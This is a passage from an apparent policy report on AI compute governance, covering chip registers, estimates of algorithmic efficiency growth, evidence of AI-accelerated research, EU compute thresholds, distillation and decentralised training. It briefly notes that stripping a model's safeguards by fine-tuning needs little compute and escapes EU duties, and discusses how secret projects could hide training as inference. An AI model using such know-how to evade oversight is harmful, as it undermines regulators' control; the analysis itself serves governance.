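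This would work well for domestic regulation but much less well for a treaty. Even on the end-2025 figures, the five companies' 71 per cent leaves almost 6 million H100 equivalents with other owners. Scher and Thiergart expect a government cheating on a ban to use many modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so starting with the largest would no longer save anything.

A register of old chips would at least tell inspectors where to look. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks governments need to start early. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, so a regulator with their records could subtract the chips owners declare to see how many are missing. Finding the missing chips would be harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s before US prosecutors broke it up. At about $25,000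 each, that is some 6,400 chips that no owner would have declared.

A government could remove old chips altogether by buying them back. It could afford to do this for the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, which cost customers about $11 billion at Epoch AI's estimated prices, around 1 per cent of what the industry now spends on AI infrastructure each year. Buying back the H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 would be much harder to justify, because those cost about $90 billion. Used chips ought to be cheaper than new ones, but owners may not sell at much of a discount. Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because compute was scarce.

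Chips should become cheaper to buy as they near the end of their commercial life. A programme could offer to buy them when cloud companies retire them, before they reach the second-hand market, where they are hardest to trace. But this would leave the chips ungoverned during their most useful years, and it wouldn't stop owners from keeping them for a secret project.

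## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

According to the main published estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about two to nine each year. Any measure that relies on counting compute becomes less effective at this rate.

### The arithmetic

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find better network designs, better training data, or a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. A method that needs a third as much compute as an older one is three times as efficient.

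If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take

*C* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. The time for a tenfold fall is ln 10 / ln *g*. At *g* = 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At *g* = 5, it gets there after about 1.4 years.

A major new chip feature takes about three years to design and, at recent growth rates, at least another two and a half to cover 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Over those five and a half years, a *g* of 3 would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 420. The training run that occupied 20,000 H100s for 195 days would then need 48 of them. It would need about 340 with a *g* of 2.1, and one with a *g* of 6. The last figure is not a sound basis for planning, because it assumes that a very uncertain rate holds for years, but small differences in *g* matter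 a great deal over a lead time this long.

### Estimates from text prediction

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard bodies of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. They then fitted scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its size and training data, which they extended to account for algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes *g* about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

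The data are noisy, and training compute rose over the same years as methods improved, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. The estimate also covers only text prediction, which is fairly different from the abilities that worry governments. It is best treated as a measure of past progress, since its data end before most of the techniques behind current models appeared.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the efficiency gains, which they put at 22,000-fold based on the 2024 estimate. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the components made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM,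 the older design that Transformers displaced, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The total gain was still below 100-fold after they added published estimates for improvements they could not test.

Most of the missing gains appeared only in comparisons of the LSTM and the Transformer at different scales. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, estimated at about 10^22 FLOP, the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two big changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic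 scale.

This account suggests that progress comes in occasional jumps. It also makes *g* depend on the baseline. In one example, developers train ever larger Transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A government that wants to know how much less compute today's capabilities will need in future should use today's methods as the baseline, because historical rates measured against LSTMs may overstate the fall.

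Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large compute budgets much more than those with small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, they think efficiency may have risen only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to a decade of better hardware. This offers hardware governance little reassurance, because a smuggler or a secret state project would have enough compute to get the full gains. An H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute. On the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used, 300 H100s could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in half a year, well above the 2023 budgets at which the full gains apply.

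They also conclude that if efficiency gains depend on scale, limits on compute should slow algorithmic progress, which favours controls more clearly. Developers under such limits cannot use or even discover methods that pay off only in larger runs. An effective export limit might therefore reduce *g* for the developers it covers.

This evidence is indirect. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude and are sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. The analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, and reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, so their figure of 2.1 is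 probably too low for the years since 2023.

### Estimates from benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, come closer to measuring useful capability, but each covers only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale to address this. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model scores about 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

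Isolating the effect of algorithms requires an estimate of how much compute alone raises capability. This estimate came from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data to train models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The most capable models were improving by 0.297 units a year more than their compute could explain. The implied *g* is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

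The range around that figure is 1 to 50. The slope of 0.168 rests on three families of four models each, and because the estimate depends on it exponentially, small errors in the slope produce large errors in the estimate. The Llama 2 family alone would give a *g* of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family 20, a result that Ho, Denain and colleagues themselves distrust. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, an assumption Gundlach and colleagues reject.

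*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. It related each model's score on one main benchmark, an exam-style test of broad knowledge called MMLU-Pro, to the model's training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress, meaning the gains in later models that compute and developer don't explain, reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

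A 7.5-fold gain spread evenly over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of those two periods gives a *g* of about 3.5. But in the regression, all of the gain came between the first period and the middle one, and none between the middle period and the last, so an annual rate from these data is shaky.

Mertens and colleagues are best known for attributing 80 to 90 per cent of the leading models' performance to the scale of their training compute. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the top model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the top model of their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose by less than their regression predicts from that increase alone, because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, since OpenAI does not publish one. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded the 16 models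 whose data came from the same source as that estimate.

Below the frontier, algorithms mattered much more. The compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller ones are included. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a single company, models near the top of the efficiency range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

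Part of this efficiency comes from using larger models that already exist. The model at the end of the 50-fold fall is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking one of its larger models and training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute figure, 10^21.4 FLOP, seems to cover only that training. Microsoft, which comes out about 60 times as efficient as small developers, trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. Anyone with access to a strong model can use these methods, but they do not show that a group without one could reach the same capability with a fiftieth of the compute.

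### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Capability measured | Data end in | Central *g* | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated from small experiments | 2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction | 2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | 2025 | about 3.5 | 1.8 years |
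| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, most capable models | 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years |

The two lower estimates cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put a lot of work into later stages, which improve benchmark scores much more than they improve text prediction. Benchmark scores also reflect any training aimed specifically at the tests. On a mathematics benchmark, Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and they suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

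The estimates also define "algorithms" differently. Mertens and colleagues separate what the whole field learned from what individual companies kept to themselves, whereas the figure of 6 includes both. Their finding that compute drives the frontier is compatible with a high *g*. A 7.5-fold efficiency gain is large, but it contributes little to the frontier when developers increase compute 5,000-fold over the same period. It is still the relevant figure for someone who can't get more compute.

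For planning up to 2025, a *g* of about 3 seems reasonable, though a careful government should be ready for anything from 2 to 10. The case for a higher *g* since then depends on what has happened inside the leading companies.

### Capability growth at the frontier

Frontier models improve through both greater efficiency and more compute, so they progress faster than efficiency alone would allow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the combination as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but the compute needed for a given capability falls only by a factor of three.

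The best-known measure of frontier progress is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that the original study also identified a possible acceleration in 2024 to a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

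None of this converts directly into a value of *g*. The capability scores from Ho, Denain and colleagues allow a rough conversion, because they predict time horizons fairly well. On their figures, the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Efficiency improvements alone, at constant compute, add about 0.3 units a year, which would multiply it by three. Efficiency would then account for a little over half of frontier progress, a much larger share than Mertens and colleagues found. They excluded reasoning models, which probably explains part of the gap.

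The trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and systematic errors in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

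*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore came easily.

A bigger problem is that the trend may not extend far beyond tasks with easily checked answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark predictions with what OpenAI and Google report about real work by their own staff. The predicted time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80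 per cent of the time, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The gap matters less for hardware governance than for forecasts about jobs, because breaking into computer systems and much of the programming in AI research have checkable results.

### AI-accelerated research

If AI speeds up research on algorithms, *g* will rise during the years it takes to deploy a governance mechanism. The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

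Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses an internal version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this acceleration.

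Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The public part of the case is good evidence that something has accelerated, but weaker evidence about the cause.

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires efficiency to grow much more than twice as fast. In the earlier example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At twice that pace, it would make two years of progress in one and grow 144-fold (12 × 12). If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of threefold. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall tenfold in about eight months. If overall progress were instead 1.4 times as fast, METR's lower figure, efficiency would have to grow about eightfold, and a tenfold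 fall would take 13 months.

These calculations are illustrative and assume that METR's index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Cotra makes the same argument from somewhat different assumptions, and estimates that efficiency gains must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If *g* was 3 before, it would now be 16 to 27. Even the lowest figure in these calculations, 8, is near the top of the range that seemed reasonable up to 2025.

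Cotra then estimates how much research labour must have sped up to produce this acceleration. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by roughly the square of the acceleration in efficiency gains, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra suggests that the true figure today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

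That argument leaves open the possibility that limited compute will slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of experiment compute would stop AI labour from helping at all. But the shortage could still start to matter later, particularly if the best algorithms appear only at larger scales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

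Evidence from Google DeepMind is harder to interpret. Naam's figures for Google, which come from a document the company published about its Gemini 4 Argon model, suggest that AI still completes much shorter pieces of real research work there than benchmarks predict. But AI can speed up research without handling long tasks alone, so the figures do not rule out an acceleration.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases. His interview remark is much weaker evidence than METR's measurements at Anthropic. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together suggests that the acceleration is smaller outside Anthropic, or at least that benchmarks show less of it.

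Some forecasters expect a much larger speed-up within the lead time of a new chip. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpret METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They now think an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If that forecast is even roughly right, no historical value of *g* is a safe guide to the compute that a dangerous capability will need by the end of 2029, when a chip feature planned today would reach customers.

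Faster progress inside one company does not immediately reduce the compute that everyone else needs for a given capability. Mertens and colleagues found that proprietary techniques contributed about as much as shared ones to the 50-fold fall below the frontier. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, as the redactions show. For a while, *g* may therefore be much higher for the leading developers than for a group that relies on published research.

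### Who benefits from efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of higher compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor can get better performance from the compute it already has.

In one illustration, a developer with a large budget is the first to reach a new capability as efficiency improves. Further improvements then bring it within reach of a developer with a moderate budget, but by that time the first developer has moved on to something more capable.

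The delay is easy to estimate if efficiency grows by a steady factor *g* each year and both developers have the same methods. If the leader trains with *R* times as much compute as a follower whose budget stays constant, the follower reaches the leader's current capability after ln *R* / ln *g* years. For a secret project with a hundredth of the leader's compute, that is 6.2 years at *g* = 2.1, 4.2 years at *g* = 3, 2.6 years at *g* = 6 and 1.3 years at *g* = 36. If the follower's compute stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for the world as a whole, the delay at *g* = 3 falls from 4.2 years to 2.3.

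A government could use this delay to learn from the large developers what a capability does before smaller, less visible groups have it. The delay is also the time it has to put a control in place once the danger is known, and even 4.2 years is shorter than the five-and-a-half-year lead time of a new chip feature. A measure started only after a leading developer has demonstrated a dangerous capability would in most of these cases come too late to keep that capability from a determined follower, unless the measure can work through firmware or inspections.

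The developers with the most compute do not always reach a capability first. Efficiency differs by up to 61-fold between developers, so an efficient company can beat a less efficient one that has many more chips, at least for smaller models. Scale-dependent algorithms, however, lengthen the delay before developers with very little compute catch up. The delay shrinks most when the leader's model is available to learn from, as Minitron's larger parent was for Nvidia. A follower that can download such a model, or train on enough of its answers, needs compute only for the last step of development.

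## Which assumptions about how AI is trained and run are failing?

The weakest assumption is that a model trained with little compute cannot do much. Developers now improve models after training by letting them compute for longer on each problem, and they can train small models to reproduce some of a large model's abilities. Frontier training still seems to need large clusters. Measures that count or locate chips are generally holding up better than those that add up the FLOP in a training run.

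### A fixed threshold marks out the risky models

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same figure into a state law later that year. On-chip limits on training and treaty caps would also need a compute threshold.

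The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against fixed compute thresholds. In a passage that Ansari quotes, she argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* summarises the argument this way: risk does not rise consistently with training compute, because much depends on how people use a model after training.

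Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as one tool among many. They think it is misguided to argue about whether capability thresholds would be better, since regulators can use both. Compute then serves as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Developers also know a model's training compute early, before they can test its capabilities. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, expects developers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts.

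This reply answers only half of Hooker's objection. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer can present evidence to the Commission and escape the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that the filter misses, but someone has to notice the model first. A cap enforced by chips would have neither remedy unless its designers added one.

The compute threshold also ought to move in two directions at once. The Commission interprets "high-impact" as matching the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. According to a figure Ansari cites, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would now have to be about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP to keep the same position relative to the frontier.

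A regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability has to lower the compute threshold instead. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 now takes about 3.7 × 10^23. The two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700, so no single threshold can serve both purposes. The lower one would also cover many ordinary models, because the Commission regards 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with only a billion weights.

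More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The number added each year is also growing, which could strain the regulators who have to review each model.

The EU has been slow to respond. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according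 to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The legal text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, without a new law or any change to hardware, but a year of discussion has not produced an amendment. A treaty cap that needs the consent of rival states would probably be harder to revise.

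Regulators also depend on developers for compute figures. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate within 30 per cent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter from civil society groups and researchers that urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. On-chip metering could help verify these claims, whatever the right threshold turns out to be.

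Location verification and chip registers don't use a training threshold, so its failure doesn't affect them. A device like FlexHEG could also keep working if the parties managed to agree on new thresholds. A FLOP cap permanently fixed in hardware would be the worst option, because the cap is the part of the rule that goes out of date fastest.

### Training compute predicts capability

Legal compute thresholds and on-chip FLOP metering both assume that training compute predicts what a model can do. Inference-time compute, reinforcement learning and distillation are weakening that relationship. If training compute stopped predicting capability, regulators could update the thresholds every month and still miss dangerous models.

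Developers can increase inference-time compute by having the model reason at greater length, or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at inference. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be well below the EU threshold. The paper also compares the EU, US and UK regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

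Whether training less and using more compute per answer saves compute overall depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and that using a hundred times as much makes up for the missing training. An H100 would then need about a minute for each improved answer, on the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used. The compute saved on training, nearly 10^26 FLOP, would be enough for about five billion such answers. A company with a billion customers would soon need more than that, so it would do better to train the larger model. A group that needs a million answers would save almost all the compute of the larger training run.

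Extra inference can replace training only within limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model's performance often stops improving after a certain amount of extra inference, and that raising this plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. But the paper also describes a case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. How far inference can replace training therefore depends on the task and the methods used with the model, which makes it hard to write rules.

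Counting inference as well would be the obvious repair. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

score = *a* × log(training FLOP) + *b* × log(inference FLOP).

Under a threshold that weights training and inference compute equally, a model with a hundredth of the training compute gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much inference. A model's training compute is a single total, but its inference compute can differ with each use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that such a threshold would apply to a way of using the model, so a developer could not establish before release whether the model exceeded it.

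Reinforcement learning counts as training, so a training-compute threshold does cover it, but it can add a lot of capability for little compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes the extra training that teaches a model to use more inference as potentially "extremely sample- and compute-efficient". The usual example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 with weights anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes it as a claimed rival to the leading proprietary systems at a fraction of the cost, built under US export restrictions.

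Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically uses less than 1 per cent. For a model at the EU threshold, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, while the duties apply only above 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission wanted to spare the many businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but the rule also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards, because doing so takes hardly any compute.

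Companies routinely train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation, because small models are cheaper to run. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute that generates non-public training text, but not the compute that trained the larger parent model. If a parent with a trillion weights generates a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), that takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with ten billion weights on that text takes another 6 × 10^22. The total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, even if training the parent took 10^26 FLOP.

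The official figure for the small model leaves out most of the computation that made it capable. This omission does less harm if the same company sells both models in the EU, because the parent model then has to meet the full requirements. It matters more when a different company develops the small model.

High training compute is still good evidence that a model is capable. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the leading models' performance, although they excluded reasoning models. Compute thresholds can therefore still identify the leading developers, which is mainly what people who defend them as a first filter want. But thresholds are a bad basis for declaring every model below them safe, because low training compute has become poor evidence that a model isn't capable.

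Measures that limit or track chips remain more effective, because longer reasoning also needs chips. Even if an export limit no longer keeps a country from training a capable model, it may still restrict how many copies the country can run and for how long. This effect is also weakening. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the price of inference at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

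Companies that run models for customers could do some of what training thresholds were meant to do, for instance by monitoring how people use the models. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 such mechanisms can build on technology already in commercial use. It rates none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models, and they don't cover models on private hardware.

### Frontier training needs one large cluster

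Regulators who no longer trust total FLOP as a measure can still look for large data centers, provided that frontier training happens in one place. Part of the 2023 US executive order relied on that assumption. It required cloud companies to report clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. This threshold was high even for training in a single building, because it would have excluded the cluster of 20,000 H100s that Sastry and colleagues describe, which can complete a 10^26 FLOP run.

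Developers concentrate their chips because ordinary training involves constant communication. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their proposed changes to the weights so the copies stay identical. If the model has ten billion weights at two bytes each, each group has to send about 20 gigabytes per step. With a step every ten seconds, that is a continuous 16 gigabits per second.

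In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the copies drift apart. The sites then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange, and all of them resume training from the result. Ansari reports that the sites that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 exchanged data once every 38 minutes. Sending 20 gigabytes at that interval requires an average of only 70 megabits per second, which a good office connection can provide.

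The copies learn partly different things while they are apart, and averaging them loses some of that learning. In the simple version of the method, each site also needs enough chips to hold and train the whole model. The amount of data exchanged grows with the model too. A one-terabyte model, the size of the leading open ones, would need about 3.5 gigabits per second at the same interval, which is easy for a data centre but beyond most volunteers with a few chips at home.

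The largest decentralised runs that Ansari cites are startups' models of up to ten billion weights, which they trained across several continents. The European Commission gives a common approximation for training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Assuming a trillion tokens, a ten-billion-weight model takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a modest figure for the frontier by now, is nearly 1,700 times as large. The cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish the decentralised run in less than three hours. Even a decentralised run ten times bigger would still be about 170 times too small.

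This gap is wide, but it partly reflects startups' budgets, so it is weak evidence about what a government with several well-equipped data centres could do. Ansari quotes researchers who find it unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, and that still seems right.

Limits on connections between chips are the measure most at risk from changes in how AI is trained. Ansari cites a warning that their usefulness is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. To matter, a limit would have to be so strict that it would interfere with much legitimate use. Exemptions for small data centres are also at risk, but governments can fix those by lowering the cutoff and paying for more inspections.

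As long as frontier training needs thousands of data-centre AI chips, a register could cover those chips and leave out laptops. Mueller, the most sceptical critic Ansari cites, therefore goes too far in arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. Ansari worries that frontier training could become hard to detect physically within a decade. This estimate is loose, but it leaves more time than the thresholds have had.

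Location verification and on-chip licences work on each chip separately, so spreading the chips across several buildings makes little difference to them. Metering still works in part, but someone would have to combine readings from several sites, and a cloud company's own records would cover only its share of a training run.

### Training and inference can be told apart from outside

Most proposals restrict large training runs but not ordinary use, so verifiers want to tell the two apart. Software that classifies workloads by their power draw and network traffic depends on the two being distinguishable, as does Scher and Thiergart's proposal to give each group of chips only a slow link to the outside.

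Training and inference have traditionally used chips in very different ways. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with steady power use, heavy traffic between the chips and little outside communication. Inference for customers runs on many small groups of chips that hardly need to communicate with each other. Its load rises and falls with demand, and text flows in and out all day. Inference takes a single forward pass through the network for each token, while training adds a backward pass that works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

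Reinforcement learning blurs the differences between training and inference because a model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them, and producing attempts is inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning also requires devices to exchange weight updates less often. Many separate groups of chips can generate attempts while a smaller cluster does the updating. From outside, most of the activity would look much like a busy chatbot service.

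In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a developer generates 100 samples of text, keeps the best 10 for training, and has to count the compute for all 100 as training compute. If the same model generates the text and is trained on it, each sample takes one unit of compute to generate, and each one kept takes three more to train on. Inference then accounts for 100 of the 130 units that legally count as training compute, or 77 per cent. The chips would do exactly the same arithmetic to generate that text for a customer.

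Inference is becoming more like training. A reasoning model can work on a single problem for hours, and *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes about as much compute as a small training run. Such jobs do not follow the daily rise and fall of customer queries, so a data centre full of them could draw steady power around the clock without training anything.

Because inference uses more compute than training, even a small error in telling them apart could hide a lot of training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* puts the ratio of training to inference compute at roughly one to four and projects a further shift towards inference. At that ratio, if 5 per cent of the compute a verifier accepted as inference were really used for training, the hidden training would equal a fifth of all declared training. On an installed base of 50 million H100 equivalents, that would be two million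 H100 equivalents.

The argument that training and inference are converging is based on how the methods work, and measurements from real clusters would make it much stronger. Some differences will probably last, because new weights have to be sent to the chips that generate the attempts, and a large model's weights can take up to a terabyte each time. Scher and Thiergart's slow link would therefore still limit how often a developer could update the model, but it would no longer cleanly separate training from inference.

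Chip counts and location checks are unaffected because they do not depend on what the chips are running. Re-running a sample of declared work also remains useful, because the verifier checks the computation itself rather than outward signs of it. But inspectors would also have to sample inference, which uses most of the compute and involves customers' private data. A treaty that left inference unmonitored would be easier to negotiate but would miss a growing part of what now goes into training a model.

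### Where the four assumptions stand

| Assumption | Measures that depend on it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold marks out the risky models | Legal thresholds, on-chip FLOP caps, treaty limits on training | Failing as a fixed line; still useful as a first filter for frontier models |
| Training compute predicts capability | All of the above, FLOP metering, rules for modified models | Still roughly true at the frontier; unreliable below it |
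| Frontier training needs one large cluster | Searches for large sites, limits on connections between chips, exemptions for small data centres | Weakening; the decentralised runs Ansari cites are over 1,000 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP |
| Training and inference can be told apart from outside | Workload classification, network limits meant to allow only inference, treaties that leave inference unmonitored | Weakening as reinforcement learning grows; few measurements so far |

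## How well have export limits based on chip specifications kept up?

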